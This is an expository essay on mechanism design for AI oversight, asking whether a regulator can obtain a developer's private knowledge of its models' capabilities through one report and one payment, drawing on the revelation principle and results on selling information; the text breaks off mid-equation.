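# Can an overseer buy an AI developer's private knowledge of its models' capabilities with one report and one payment?

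## The overseer's problem and the revelation principle

A company that trains a large AI model learns things about it that outsiders cannot easily check, such as what the model can do with its safeguards off, which tests went badly, and how much business the company would lose by holding it back. Regulators, government safety institutes and auditors want some of this knowledge because their own decisions depend on it. Economists call this asymmetric information, and mechanism design is the branch of theory that studies how to write rules that make it worthwhile for people with private knowledge to share it. The practical question for an overseer with money to spend is whether one question and one payment are enough, or whether it needs several rounds of talks, or deposits, fines, documents and inspections.

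The gap in knowledge is widest for models that a developer uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators have no independent way to learn which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. The law can make this problem circular. To show that a law covers a developer, a regulator needs to know the developer's training compute and its models' capabilities and uses, but it has no authority to demand that information until it has shown that the law applies. Such models can matter a good deal, and Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at two leading developers worry about models the public has never used. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists four kinds of information that would help an outsider: a model's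 capabilities, its usage, the safety measures around it and the governance of its use. Capabilities matter most to an overseer deciding whether to restrict a model.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, explicitly treat this kind of oversight as a mechanism design problem. The regulator designs the rules, and the company that provides the model holds the private information. The provider can act strategically on what it knows, and any finite test gives the regulator only a noisy measurement of how the model behaves. Singh and colleagues assume that what happens to one provider does not depend on what the others do, so they consider each provider separately. We can likewise start with one overseer and one developer.

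### Who knows what, and what the overseer can buy

The overseer is any body that wants to know what a model can do and has the power to pay, fine or restrict the developer. It has a rough idea of how common dangerous models are, but only the developer knows whether this one is dangerous. Economists call what a party privately knows its *type*. The developer's type consists of whether its model is dangerous and how much a restriction would cost the company.

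A *mechanism* is the set of rules that the overseer announces at the start. The rules specify the messages each participant may send and the outcome that follows from each combination of messages, a formulation that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. For the overseer, an outcome is a payment together with a decision to restrict or not. In a *direct* mechanism, the overseer asks the developer only for its type. Such a mechanism is *incentive compatible* if the developer does at least as well by answering truthfully as by telling any lie. In a *one-round, single-payment* mechanism, each side sends at most one message and there is one payment.

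A developer may also be free to decline the arrangement. The *participation constraint* requires that taking part leave the developer no worse off than staying out. How strict this is depends on what happens to a developer that stays out. In the example below, such a developer receives no money and faces no restriction.

The benchmark is *optimal cost*, the lowest expected payment with which any mechanism, however complicated, gets the overseer the same information and the same decision. *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Paes Leme, 2012) takes the seller's side and defines optimal revenue as the largest sum R such that, for every small amount ε, some mechanism brings in R − ε. Optimal cost is likewise a limit, the smallest sum that the overseer can come as close to as it likes. Part of that sum may cover what the developer loses. Anything the overseer pays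 beyond that because the developer knows more is an *information rent*.

What does the money buy? It could buy a bare claim, such as "our model cannot help anyone build a weapon". A false claim of this kind costs no more to make than a true one. It could buy *hard evidence*, meaning a document or test result that the developer can withhold but cannot forge. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Score-based mechanisms*, draw the line by the cost of faking: an agent can misstate soft information for free, whereas the usual models of evidence make a forgery infinitely expensive. (They themselves study the cases in between, where a forgery is possible at a price.)

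The overseer could also pay for tests that nobody has run yet. The developer then does not know the results either, so the overseer has to pay for effort as well as honesty. Otherwise, a developer could skip the hard tests and truthfully report that it had found nothing. Economists call the problem of getting people to share what they know adverse selection, and the problem of getting them to do work that others cannot see moral hazard (Myerson's 2007 Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*). Bare claims involve only adverse selection, and they are the natural place to begin because an overseer that could trust them would need nothing else.

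### Why a flat price can fail

Suppose a developer's new model is dangerous with probability 0.3. The overseer wants to restrict the model if it is dangerous and leave it alone if it is safe. Without a mechanism, the overseer will not restrict it. A restriction would cost the developer $10 million if the model is dangerous and $4 million if it is safe.

The simplest scheme asks the developer which it is and attaches a flat payment to each answer. The answer "dangerous" brings a restriction and a payment p(dangerous). The answer "safe" brings no restriction and a payment p(safe). A developer with a dangerous model ends up with p(dangerous) − 10 if it tells the truth and with p(safe) if it lies, so it tells the truth only if

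$$p(\text{dangerous}) - p(\text{safe}) \ge 10.$$

A developer with a safe model ends up with p(safe) if it tells the truth and with p(dangerous) − 4 if it lies. It tells the truth only if

$$p(\text{dangerous}) - p(\text{safe}) \le 4.$$

No number is at least 10 and at most 4, so no pair of flat payments works.

Suppose the overseer offers 5 to any developer that admits to a dangerous model and accepts the restriction. A developer with a dangerous model would lose 5 by confessing, so it doesn't. A developer with a safe model confesses falsely and gains 1 after the restriction's cost of 4. The overseer therefore pays 5 with probability 0.7, an expected 3.5, and restricts all the safe models and none of the dangerous ones. Any price between 4 and 10 leads to the same restrictions. Below 4 nobody confesses. At 10 or more everybody does, so the overseer restricts every model and pays at least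 10 each time. The restrictions would cost developers 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 on average, so at a price of 10 the remaining 4.2 is information rent, all of which goes to developers with safe models.

Fines that depend only on the developer's report do not make the scheme work, because a fine is a negative payment and both conditions concern only the difference between the two payments. If the overseer fined every developer 20 for answering "safe", every developer would answer "dangerous". If the overseer could compel developers to participate, it could lower both payments together, but the difference between them would still have to be at least 10 and at most 4.

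Now swap the two costs, so that a restriction costs the dangerous model's developer 4 and the safe model's developer 10. Truthful answers now require a difference of at least 4 and at most 10. A payment of 4 for admitting danger, with nothing for the answer "safe", is enough. The developer with the dangerous model breaks even, and the developer with the safe model would lose 6 by a false confession. The overseer pays 4 with probability 0.3, an expected 1.2. It cannot pay less, because a developer that is free to stay out will not accept a restriction that costs it 4 for any smaller sum. So 1.2 is the optimal cost here, and one report with one payment attains it, without any information rent. (At exactly 4 the dangerous model's developer is indifferent between confession and a lie. A payment of 4.01 removes the doubt and raises the expected cost to 1.203, which is why the definition of optimal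 cost has to speak of coming as close as one likes.)

A flat price therefore sorts developers only if the one with the dangerous model loses less from the restriction. The overseer is buying the restriction, and it infers danger from who is willing to sell. The developers willing to accept the lowest price sell first, and the inference is right if their models are the dangerous ones.

Either ordering is plausible for AI. The skill that makes a model dangerous may also make it valuable. A model that finds security holes in software is useful both to people who repair software and to people who attack it, so its developer would give up a lot by shelving it. But a developer that knows its model is dangerous may expect lawsuits and scandal after a release, and may be partly inclined to hold it back anyway. An overseer that is unsure should probably plan for the unfavourable ordering. If it offers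 a flat price because it wrongly assumes the favourable ordering, it pays developers of safe models to shelve them while the dangerous models are released.

### The revelation principle

Flat payments may be too crude. The overseer could instead negotiate in stages, draw lots, offer a choice of partial restrictions, or take an opening statement and then cross-examine. There are infinitely many such schemes, but the revelation principle makes it unnecessary to check them one by one. An equilibrium of a mechanism is a situation in which each party does the best it can for itself, given the rules and what the others do. The principle states that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, some incentive-compatible direct mechanism produces the same outcome.

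The revelation principle came out of the study of voting. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, used a more general theorem about games to prove that every significant voting system that leaves nothing to chance gives some voter an occasion to misrepresent his preferences. According to the Academy's survey, that paper contains the first version of the principle. Several economists then independently extended it to situations where people are uncertain about one another's information, among them Myerson (1977), in *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1979. Myerson later extended it to hidden actions and to mechanisms with many stages.

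The proof is short. Fix a mechanism and an equilibrium. Write m(t) for the message that a developer of type t sends in that equilibrium; if the mechanism has several rounds, m(t) is its complete plan for all of them. Now construct a direct mechanism. The developer reports some type t′, true or false, and the new rules give it exactly the outcome that m(t′) would have brought under the old ones. Could a developer of type t gain by reporting t′? Under the old rules it could have sent m(t′) and it preferred m(t). In symbols, if h(m) is the outcome that follows m, and u(x, t) is the value of outcome x to type t, then

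$$u\big(h(m(t)),\,t\big) \;\ge\; u\big(h(m(t')),\,t\big) \quad \text{for every } t'.$$

Under the old rules, this inequality means that m(t) was a best choice for type t. Under the new rules, the left side is what type t gets from an honest report and the right side is what it gets from a lie, so honesty is a best choice and leads to the same outcome for everyone as before.

The direct mechanism plays each type's best strategy on its behalf. Suppose that under some drawn-out procedure, a developer with a dangerous model does best by stonewalling for two rounds and then settling for 12. Under the direct mechanism, the developer reports its type and, if it reports "dangerous", receives 12 at once. Myerson describes a trustworthy mediator who works out the lies that everyone would have told and then acts on them. The developer has no reason to deceive this mediator, since in equilibrium "nobody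 can gain by lying to himself". People are no more honest by nature than before, and honesty is no cheaper, because the direct mechanism pays the developer what it would have got by bluffing.

For the running example, the principle turns a failure of flat payments into a failure of everything that relies on the developer's word. By the principle it is enough to look at direct mechanisms, including those that use chance. Let x(D) and x(S) be the probabilities of a restriction after the reports "dangerous" and "safe", and let P(D) and P(S) be the expected payments. With the original costs of 10 and 4, truthful reporting by both types requires

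$$10\,[x(D)-x(S)] \;\le\; P(D)-P(S) \;\le\; 4\,[x(D)-x(S)].$$

Both inequalities can hold only if x(D) is no larger than x(S). If the outcome depends only on what the developer says, the overseer therefore cannot restrict dangerous models more often than safe ones, no matter how many rounds it adds or how it combines lotteries and menus. If the overseer found another restriction that hurt the developer of a safe model more than the developer of a dangerous one, it would be back in the favourable case. Otherwise it needs something that depends on the model itself, such as a payment tied to a test result or a document that the developer cannot forge.

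The principle can also be used to find the best mechanism when a tolerable one exists. Myerson considers a sale in which the seller values an object at either 0 or 80 dollars and the buyer values it at either 100 or 20, with even odds in each case. Each knows only his own value. A trade would benefit both unless the seller's value is 80 and the buyer's is 20. A natural plan, in which a mediator asks for both values and recommends the price halfway between them, gives both sides a reason to lie. If the buyer is honest, a seller who values the object at 0 expects a profit of 30 if he says so and 45 if he claims 80. Myerson then writes down the conditions under which neither side gains by lying and both are willing to take part, and looks for the plan that meets them with the most trade. Under the best plan that treats the two sides alike, trade happens only five times in six when the seller's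 value is 0 and the buyer's is 20, or when the seller's is 80 and the buyer's is 100.

So beneficial trades fail with an overall probability of 1/12, and by the revelation principle, no bargaining procedure that treats the two traders alike can lower that probability. The loss occurs because each trader has private information that they cannot prove. Optimal cost gives the overseer a similar benchmark, separating the expense that any scheme would incur from the expense that a better scheme could save.

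### One report, but perhaps many payments

The revelation principle guarantees one truthful report by the informed party at the start. It does not determine how long the proceedings run afterwards, so it does not show that one report and one payment are always enough.

When a buyer of ordinary goods reports his type, little remains beyond payment and delivery. A seller of information can deliver it in pieces and charge for each, so Babaioff and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mechanism. In a *revelation mechanism*, the buyer reports his type at the outset and nothing afterwards, but a long sequence of partial disclosures and payments may follow. In a *one-round revelation mechanism*, at most one disclosure and at most one payment follow the report. The revelation principle guarantees that a revelation mechanism does as well as any other, but separate theorems are needed to determine whether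 a one-round mechanism does too.

In their model, the holder of the information writes the rules and the buyer has the private type. An overseer that buys from a developer writes the rules itself, but the distinction still applies. A developer might state its type once and then hand over its biology tests for one payment, its cyber tests for another, and so on.

Paying in instalments could matter because a buyer may quit partway through. Babaioff and colleagues call a buyer *committed* if he will finish the protocol even after sending dishonest messages, and *uncommitted* if he may quit whenever that benefits him. The obvious time to quit is after receiving the information but before paying for it. The order and size of the payments can therefore affect how much an uncommitted buyer ends up paying, even with a single report at the start.

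The overseer's own *commitment*, its ability to bind itself to carry out the mechanism, is just as important. In the favourable case, the overseer promises 4 to a developer that admits its model is dangerous. After the admission, an overseer with legal power to impose the restriction could impose it and keep the 4. A developer that expects this will answer "safe". The simulation argument then fails, because it depends on the rules staying fixed after the overseer learns the type. *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration* (2026) credits Laffont and Tirole (1988) with first showing that the standard principle fails when the designer cannot commit. The same paper describes a solution in which a trustworthy mediator runs the mechanism and controls what the designer sees. Bester and Strausz (2007) proved that this works under certain conditions on how the parties'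 preferences vary with type. For AI oversight, the mediator might be an independent body that receives the developer's report and passes on only the decision and the bill, although someone would still have to make sure that the overseer paid it.

Hard evidence makes the proof fail at another step. The argument that type t would not want to report t′ relies on type t having been able to send m(t′) under the old rules. If m(t′) includes a document that only type t′ has, type t never had that option, so we can't infer from its old behaviour whether it would now want to claim to be t′. Perez-Richet and Skreta credit Green and Laffont (1986) with discovering this failure.

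### When several parties hold the information

The Academy's survey adds that a direct mechanism may have worse equilibria besides the one in which everybody tells the truth, and that the revelation principle doesn't predict which one people will play. The field of implementation theory grew out of the attempt to design mechanisms in which every equilibrium is good.

The worry hardly arises with a single developer, because if truth is strictly better for it than every lie, truth-telling is the only equilibrium. In the favourable case, the payment of 4.01 makes truth strictly better. But an overseer may want to question two developers, or a developer and the outside firm that tested its model, and then each party's best answer can depend on what it expects the other to say.

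Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, published on November 24, 2026, works out how much the principle takes for granted in such cases. Ordinarily a designer judges a mechanism by looking at the range of results that its equilibria might give her. She might fix on the best, fear the worst, or settle somewhere in between. Whitmeyer proves that she can confine herself to truthful direct mechanisms in every environment if and only if she judges each mechanism by her favourite equilibrium. Economists already knew that optimism of this kind is sufficient. The new part is that it is necessary: for a designer who gives any weight to the worse equilibria, there are situations in which some indirect mechanism beats every direct one. (The theorem assumes that her judgement varies smoothly with the set of possible results.)

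Whitmeyer's simplest example has two parties, each with two equally likely types. Each party wants to be honest if the other is honest and to lie if the other lies, because it is worse off only when one lies and the other doesn't. A direct mechanism has a truthful equilibrium, which is the best one for the designer, but it also has an equilibrium in which both lie and another in which both are honest half the time. Whitmeyer then gives each party an extra message that corresponds to no type. He sets the payoffs so that sending this message is always better than lying and, once nobody lies, telling the truth is better than sending it, so only the truthful equilibrium remains. A direct mechanism cannot do this because it has exactly as many messages as types. To give the designer her best result, it must use every message to tell the types apart, which leaves none that could always be better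 than lying.

Whitmeyer shows that when two or more parties each have private information and the designer does not know how likely the various types are, the principle can fail even for a fully optimistic designer, because the same report may be worth making under one set of odds and not under another. If the parties report the odds along with their types, the principle holds again, provided the designer is optimistic. The odds do not affect a single developer's choice of report, so the figure 0.3 appears in the overseer's expected cost but in neither of the developer's truth-telling conditions.

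Payments remove most of the difficulty. Whitmeyer's last result assumes that the designer can set payments freely, that each party cares only about its own type and money, and that the parties' types are statistically independent. Under those assumptions, the designer can get arbitrarily close to the outcome of any equilibrium of any mechanism by using a direct mechanism whose *only* equilibrium is the truthful one.

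The method is to add a side bet between the parties. Take two developers, each with a dangerous model with probability 0.3, and let the second pay the first an amount proportional to

$$(d_1 - 0.3)\,(d_2 - 0.3),$$

where d₁ is 1 if the first developer reports danger and 0 if it does not, and d₂ is the same for the second. The product is 0.49 if both report danger, −0.21 if only one does and 0.09 if neither does. When the second developer is truthful, the first expects 0.3 × 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.21 = 0 from reporting danger and −0.3 × 0.21 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0 from reporting safety. Against an honest opponent the bet is worth nothing either way, so it leaves the original reasons for honesty untouched.

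The bet is worth something to a developer when the other one lies. Suppose the second developer always says "safe". The first then wins by saying "safe" too, which gives the second a reason to say "dangerous". The first gains when the reports match and the second gains when they differ, as in the game of matching pennies, and the only equilibrium of these bets is for both to report danger 30 per cent of the time. Whitmeyer shows that if the stakes are large enough, and are scaled up at different rates for different parties, the bets eliminate every equilibrium except the one in which each developer reports its own type correctly.

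An overseer may be unable to make the bets large enough. They have to outweigh everything else the developers stand to gain or lose, and many developers have *limited liability*, a cap on what the overseer can make them pay. Independence is also an assumption that may not hold, since two companies that train similar models by similar methods may well find the same dangerous capability in both.

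## Theorems: when one message and one payment are the best way to trade information

The revelation principle does not settle how much has to happen after the report. Babaioff and colleagues worked out when a seller of information needs only one disclosure and one payment. This depends on whether the seller's information is statistically independent of the buyer's, and on whether the buyer can walk away. Their theorems concern a seller who wants revenue, so an overseer that wants to save money has to adapt them.

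### What a secret is worth

In their model, the seller ("she") privately observes a signal ω and the buyer ("he") privately observes a signal θ. Each signal has finitely many possible values. After dealing with the seller, the buyer chooses an action a and receives a reward u(θ, ω, a). Both parties know the function u and the joint distribution μ(ω, θ), which gives the probability of each pair of signals. For example, an advertiser choosing which advertisement to show a website visitor knows what the visitor has looked at on the site (θ), while a data broker knows the visitor's age and income (ω). The buyer's signal, called his type, may be a clue to ω, a description of his own tastes, or both.

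Without help, the buyer takes the action with the highest average reward given θ. If he learns ω, he can take the best action for each value of ω. The secret is worth the difference to him:

$$\xi(\theta)=E\Big[\max_a u(\theta,\omega,a)\,\Big|\,\theta\Big]-\max_a E\big[u(\theta,\omega,a)\,\big|\,\theta\big].$$

Babaioff and colleagues illustrate this with a locked box and two keys, only one of which fits. The buyer may try one key, and the seller knows which one fits. The object inside is worth 3 to one type of buyer and 5 to the other, and the two types are equally likely. If each key is equally likely to fit, a buyer who guesses opens the box half the time, so the secret is worth 1.5 to the low type and 2.5 to the high type. No voluntary scheme can bring in more than the average of these values, 2.

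The seller can use any *protocol* that can be written as a finite tree. At some points in the tree the buyer chooses a message. At others the seller sends one, with probabilities that depend on ω and are fixed in advance. At the rest, one side pays the other a fixed sum. Each message or payment leads one step down the tree until play reaches a leaf. The buyer then updates his beliefs about ω based on the path and chooses his action. Free samples, instalments, refunds and haggling can all be represented this way. If τ(ℓ) is the net amount the buyer has paid by the time he reaches leaf ℓ, the seller's revenue is the expected value of τ.

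The seller draws up the tree before she sees ω and then follows it. If she chose her price after seeing ω, the price would reveal some of what she knows. She never lies about ω, but the buyer may lie about θ when it benefits him. Even a committed buyer can decline to take part at the start, and he joins only if he does not expect to lose by it.

### Ways to charge for it

The simplest protocol is the *sealed envelope*. The seller writes down ω, seals it in an envelope and posts a price t. Every buyer with ξ(θ) ≥ t buys, so her expected revenue is t times the probability that a buyer does so. In the box example, both types buy at a price of 1.5, and she earns 1.5. At a price of 2.5 only the high type buys, and she earns 1.25 on average.

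Information is easier to divide than most goods. A seller who knows two bits can sell one of them, or only whether the two are equal, or a deliberately unreliable version of the truth. In the slides for a talk on the paper, Babaioff and colleagues describe an informant who sells to a spy. If the informant charges 50 for everything, only half of the possible spies would buy, so the average revenue is 25. If the informant also offers a lesser piece of information for 0.5, the other half buy that, and the average rises to 25.25.

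Babaioff and colleagues use the name *Pricing Mappings* for this kind of menu, in which each entry pairs a fixed price with a possibly noisy signal about ω. The buyer picks an entry, pays, and then sees the signal. Under *Pricing Outcomes*, he picks an entry, sees the signal, and then pays an amount that depends on it. For example, the seller might charge 3 if the right key is key 0 and nothing if it is key 1. This is useful only if buyers hold different beliefs about the keys, because then some buyers expect to pay less than others under the same price list.

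### Independent signals: pay first, then learn

Suppose ω and θ are independent, so the buyer can't learn anything about the secret from his type. Babaioff and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.1) that a menu of fixed prices can extract as much revenue from an uncommitted buyer as any protocol can extract from a committed one. One round is therefore enough, and the buyer's freedom to leave doesn't reduce the seller's maximum revenue.

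The proof begins with an arbitrary protocol and the buyer's best strategy in it. When the seller's signal is ω and a buyer of type θ follows his strategy, play ends at a random leaf. Call that leaf Z(ω, θ). The new protocol has three steps:

1. The buyer reports a type θ′, true or false.
2. He pays the average total that type θ′ used to pay, which is the expected value of τ(Z(ω, θ′)).
3. The seller looks at ω, draws a leaf from the distribution of Z(ω, θ′) and tells the buyer which leaf it was.

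The name of the leaf gives the buyer the same information about ω as the path to it did, so an honest buyer learns as much as before and pays the same on average. A buyer of type θ who reports θ′ learns what he would have learned by imitating type θ′ in the old protocol, and he pays what that would have cost him on average. He doesn't gain by lying, because imitation didn't benefit him in the old protocol. He also doesn't gain by leaving, because he pays before he learns anything and owes nothing afterward.

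Independence enters at one point only, the claim that the liar pays what imitation would have cost him. The seller computed the price for report θ′ with the beliefs about ω that a buyer of type θ′ holds. The liar would have averaged the old payments with his own beliefs. The two averages agree if

$$E\big[\tau(Z(\omega,\theta'))\mid\theta\big]=E\big[\tau(Z(\omega,\theta'))\mid\theta'\big],$$

and independence guarantees this, because every type then holds the same beliefs about ω.

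The box shows how the step fails without independence. Suppose the low type correctly believes that key 0 fits with probability 0.4, and the high type correctly believes that it fits with probability 0.6. The secret is now worth 1.2 to the low type and 2 to the high type, since each can already guess right six times in ten. Suppose the seller reveals the key and charges a committed buyer 3 for key 0 and nothing for key 1. The low type expects to pay 1.2, which he is just willing to pay, and the high type expects to pay 1.8. The seller earns 1.5 on average. If she replaces these payments with each type's average, anyone who reports the low type gets the same information for 1.2, and anyone who reports the high type gets it for 1.8. Everybody then reports the low type, and her revenue falls to 1.2. If both types had thought the keys equally likely, each would have expected to pay 1.5, and the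 conversion would have changed nothing.

### Correlated signals: learn first, then pay

Even with correlation, a single round is enough if the buyer is committed. Babaioff and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that in this case some version of Pricing Outcomes earns as much as any protocol. They keep the construction above but drop the averaging. The buyer reports θ′, and the seller draws a leaf ℓ from the distribution of Z(ω, θ′) and announces it. The buyer then pays τ(ℓ), the total the old protocol would have collected on the way to that leaf.

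If someone of type θ lies and claims to be type θ′, he now reaches each leaf with the same probability, and owes the same payment there, as if he had imitated θ′ under the old rules. His expected payment is therefore unchanged, whatever he believes about ω. The proof no longer requires independence because nobody has to average over another type's beliefs.

The drawback is that the payment has to come last, when the buyer already knows everything he is going to learn and would leave without paying unless he were committed. The seller cannot solve this by billing him before revealing the secret, because the amount would reveal the secret. For example, a buyer who owes 3 knows that key 0 fits. Babaioff and colleagues suggest a large deposit as a remedy. They also show that without payments from seller to buyer, extra rounds can earn the seller strictly more than a single round.

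### Computing the best menu

These theorems narrow the search to menus, but a menu entry can still use any number of different signals. Babaioff and colleagues deal with this by describing a signal through the belief it leaves behind. Let p be the buyer's initial belief about ω, and consider the independent case. A menu entry for type θ then amounts to a list of possible later beliefs q, each with a probability x_θ(q), whose average is p. Let v_θ(q) be the reward that type θ expects from his best action when he holds belief q. If he takes the entry meant for type θ′ and pays its price, he can expect

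$$U(\theta,\theta')=\sum_q x_{\theta'}(q)\,v_\theta(q)-t_{\theta'}.$$

The best menu solves

$$\max \sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\,t_\theta$$

subject to, for all types θ and θ′ and all values of ω,

$$U(\theta,\theta)\;\ge\;v_\theta(p),$$

$$U(\theta,\theta)\;\ge\;U(\theta,\theta'),$$

$$\sum_q x_\theta(q)\,q(\omega)=p(\omega),$$

with no negative prices or probabilities. The first condition makes the buyer willing to take part and the second makes him willing to report honestly. The third ensures that the later beliefs average out to the initial one, as they must for anyone who updates correctly. Every expression is linear in the unknowns x and t, so this is a linear program, a type of problem for which efficient general methods exist.

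The seller needs to consider only finitely many of the infinitely many beliefs q. The space of beliefs divides into regions within which each type's best action stays the same. If a signal leaves the buyer with a belief inside a region, the seller can replace that signal with a lottery over the region's corners without changing any type's expected reward. The corners may still be very numerous, so Babaioff and colleagues solve the dual program, which has few unknowns and many constraints. Such a program can be solved efficiently given a fast way to find a constraint that a proposed solution violates, and they provide one. The running time grows only polynomially in m, the number of values of ω, and n, the number of buyer types. With correlated signals, the objective contains products of a signal's probability and its price. They treat each product as a single unknown, which makes the program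 linear again.

An optimal menu never needs more than m + n − 1 signals per entry, but it may need nearly that many even when the secret is a single bit. The seller then answers a yes-or-no question with one of many signals, each indicating a different probability of yes, so that each type of buyer finds only his own entry worth its price.

*Selling Information Through Consulting* (Chen, Xu and Zheng, 2019) simplified the computation. Its seller acts as a consultant who hears the buyer's type, charges a fee and recommends an action. Because the recommendations serve as the signals, there are only as many signals as actions, and one linear program of polynomial size gives the answer directly. The paper also studies buyers with limited budgets. With independent signals, one payment in advance remains optimal if the seller knows the budget, but not if only the buyer knows it.

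### What a single price can lose

A one-round scheme may have a separate menu entry for every type of buyer, while a sealed envelope has only one entry. With n types, the best envelope earns at least 1/n of what the best protocol earns. No protocol can collect more than the average worth of the secret, which is the sum of μ(θ)ξ(θ) over the n types. At least one type contributes 1/n or more of that sum, and if the seller sets the price just below what the secret is worth to that type, at least that type will buy.

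Babaioff and colleagues give an example in which the loss is that large, up to a constant factor. The secret is 0 or 1 with even odds. Buyer type k, for k from 1 to n, occurs with probability proportional to 1/2^k. He can undertake a project that earns him 2^k if the secret is 1 and loses him a large sum if it is 0. He goes ahead only if he is more than 1 − 1/T^k sure of a 1, for some large number T, so higher types need more certainty. The secret is worth 2^k/2 to type k. The seller earns at most 1 whatever price she posts for the envelope, because the doubling values and the halving probabilities offset each other.

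Now suppose the seller offers each type k a signal that is wrong with probability 1/T^(k+1). This signal is almost as useful to type k as the truth. Higher types need more certainty than it gives, so it is worthless to them, and lower types find it too expensive. The seller can therefore charge each type nearly the full value of the secret to that type. She earns about n/2 in total, so with ten types she earns about 5 instead of 1.

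The example is extreme, and later work shows how much depends on the distribution of buyer types. *Is Selling Complete Information (Approximately) Optimal?* (Bergemann, Cai and colleagues, 2022) compares selling everything at one price with offering the best menu of signals that the buyer pays for in advance. When the secret has two values and the buyer has two possible actions, the single price earns at least half as much as the menu. With m actions instead of two, the menu can earn more by a factor proportional to m. With three values and three actions, that factor can grow without limit as the number of buyer types increases, even if the buyer only has to match his action to the secret. But if buyers' beliefs in that matching problem are uniformly distributed, selling everything at one price is exactly optimal.

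### Pass marks and persuasion

Liu, Shen and Xu (2021), in *Optimal Pricing of Information*, found an explicit formula for the best way to sell information to a buyer who either acts or takes a safe alternative worth 0, which is a common kind of decision. His payoff from acting is α(q)[t + β(q)], where t is his private type, q is the seller's secret, t and q are independent, and α(q) is never negative. Liu and colleagues allow the seller any sequence of disclosures and payments and prove that she loses nothing by merging them into one disclosure and one advance payment. In the best scheme, the buyer reports t and pays, and the seller tells him only whether β(q) is above a threshold she has chosen for his type.

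Their example is a credit bureau that knows the probability q that a loan applicant will repay. A lender of type t earns qt − 2 on average from the loan. Let q be uniform between 0 and 1, and t uniform between 2 and 3. Lenders with t below 2.5 pay nothing and learn nothing. A lender with t = 3 pays 1/12, and the bureau recommends the loan whenever q is at least 2/3, this lender's break-even point. A lender with t = 2.75 pays 0.07, and the bureau recommends the loan only if q is at least 0.8, although this lender would profit from any applicant above 0.73. The bureau doesn't recommend every profitable loan to middling lenders because the best lenders would otherwise pose as middling ones.

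Liu and colleagues also give a condition under which charging a single price for the full secret earns at least 1/e of the optimal revenue, about 37 per cent. The condition is that, among buyers who value the secret at a given amount or more, the share who value it at barely more than that amount never falls as the amount rises. Without this condition, the fraction of the optimal revenue earned can be arbitrarily close to zero.

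*Selling an Item through Persuasion* (Fan and Shen, 2024) extends the one-round result to a seller who owns an object and has private information about its quality. She may talk privately with each of several buyers, for as many rounds as she likes, before offering the object to anyone. Fan and Shen prove that she can do equally well if every buyer reports his type once, she offers the object to at most one of them, and that buyer pays only if he accepts. The offer serves as the disclosure, because a buyer who receives it can infer something about the quality. The seller accounts for that inference when she sets her price.

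Fan and Shen contrast this with the sale of pure information, where extra rounds can raise revenue. But they assume that quality and types are all independent, and under independence one round is enough for pure information as well. The object does change the timing of payment, because the buyer pays when he gets what he wants. An overseer that pays for a restriction when it takes effect is in a similar position.

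### The overseer as designer

Although the developer holds the secret, it corresponds to the buyer in these models, and the overseer corresponds to the seller. The buyer may lie, so the rules have to get him to reveal his type. The seller always reveals her signal truthfully, so casting the developer as the seller would assume away the overseer's problem. Like the seller, the overseer writes the rules without knowing θ. If we count the overseer's payments as negative revenue, it minimises its cost by maximising its revenue.

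Two differences remain. The overseer wants to learn θ, the developer's type, and it also takes the final action, either restricting the model or leaving it alone. The signal ω becomes whatever the overseer knows privately, such as the result of its own test, and the overseer may have no private knowledge.

The result below does not appear in Babaioff and colleagues' paper. It is a derivation that applies their method for committed buyers to the overseer's problem, and it rests on the following assumptions:

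- The overseer carries out its announced rules, including the decision and every payment it owes.
- A developer that joins stays until the end, and the overseer can collect any fine that the rules impose.
- The developer knows its type when it decides whether to join, and it joins if its expected payoff is at least what it would get by staying out.
- The developer cares about the decision and about the expected total of the payments, but not about their timing or their riskiness.
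- Every type of developer can send every message, so there is no hard evidence, and the developer has no hidden work to do.
- If the developer is indifferent between two reports, it makes the one that the overseer intended.

Under these assumptions, for every protocol there is another with one report and one final payment that leads to the same decisions at the same expected cost.

To see why, take any protocol, with as many questions, tests, rewards and fines as you like. Every path through it ends in a decision d, equal to 1 for a restriction and 0 otherwise, and in a net payment τ from the overseer to the developer, which is negative if the fines exceed the rewards. Fix the best plan for each type of developer. In the new protocol, the developer reports a type θ′. The overseer looks at ω and works out where the old protocol would have ended if type θ′ had followed its plan, drawing lots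 wherever the old protocol did. It then carries out that decision and makes the whole net payment at once. If a restriction costs type θ an amount c_θ, a developer of that type expects

$$\sum_\omega \mu(\omega\mid\theta)\;E\big[\tau(Z(\omega,\theta'))-c_\theta\,d(Z(\omega,\theta'))\big]$$

from the report θ′. It would have expected exactly this under the old rules if it had imitated type θ′. It preferred its own plan then, so it prefers the truth now. Its payoff has not changed, so it still joins, and the overseer's decisions and expected cost are the same as before. The argument works whether or not ω and θ are correlated.

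Suppose an overseer pays a developer $1 million for an opening statement and then tests the model. If the model passes, the overseer pays another $2 million. If the model fails, the overseer takes back the $1 million and fines the developer $5 million. In the collapsed version, the developer makes its report, the overseer runs the test, and the two settle with one payment. The overseer pays $3 million after a pass or collects $5 million after a failure.

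*Coarse Screening* (2026) studies a seller who may gather information after a buyer reports his type. It explains that the revelation principle still applies because the seller commits to her mechanism before she hears the report. An overseer can likewise choose its tests based on the developer's report, as long as it has announced in advance how it will choose them.

The linear program also carries over, and becomes simpler. Let x(θ, ω) be the probability of a restriction that the overseer wants after report θ and test result ω, and let P(θ, ω) be the payment. The overseer minimises

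$$\sum_{\theta,\omega}\mu(\theta,\omega)\,P(\theta,\omega)$$

subject to, for all types θ and θ′,

$$\sum_\omega \mu(\omega\mid\theta)\big[P(\theta,\omega)-c_\theta x(\theta,\omega)\big]\;\ge\;\sum_\omega \mu(\omega\mid\theta)\big[P(\theta',\omega)-c_\theta x(\theta',\omega)\big],$$

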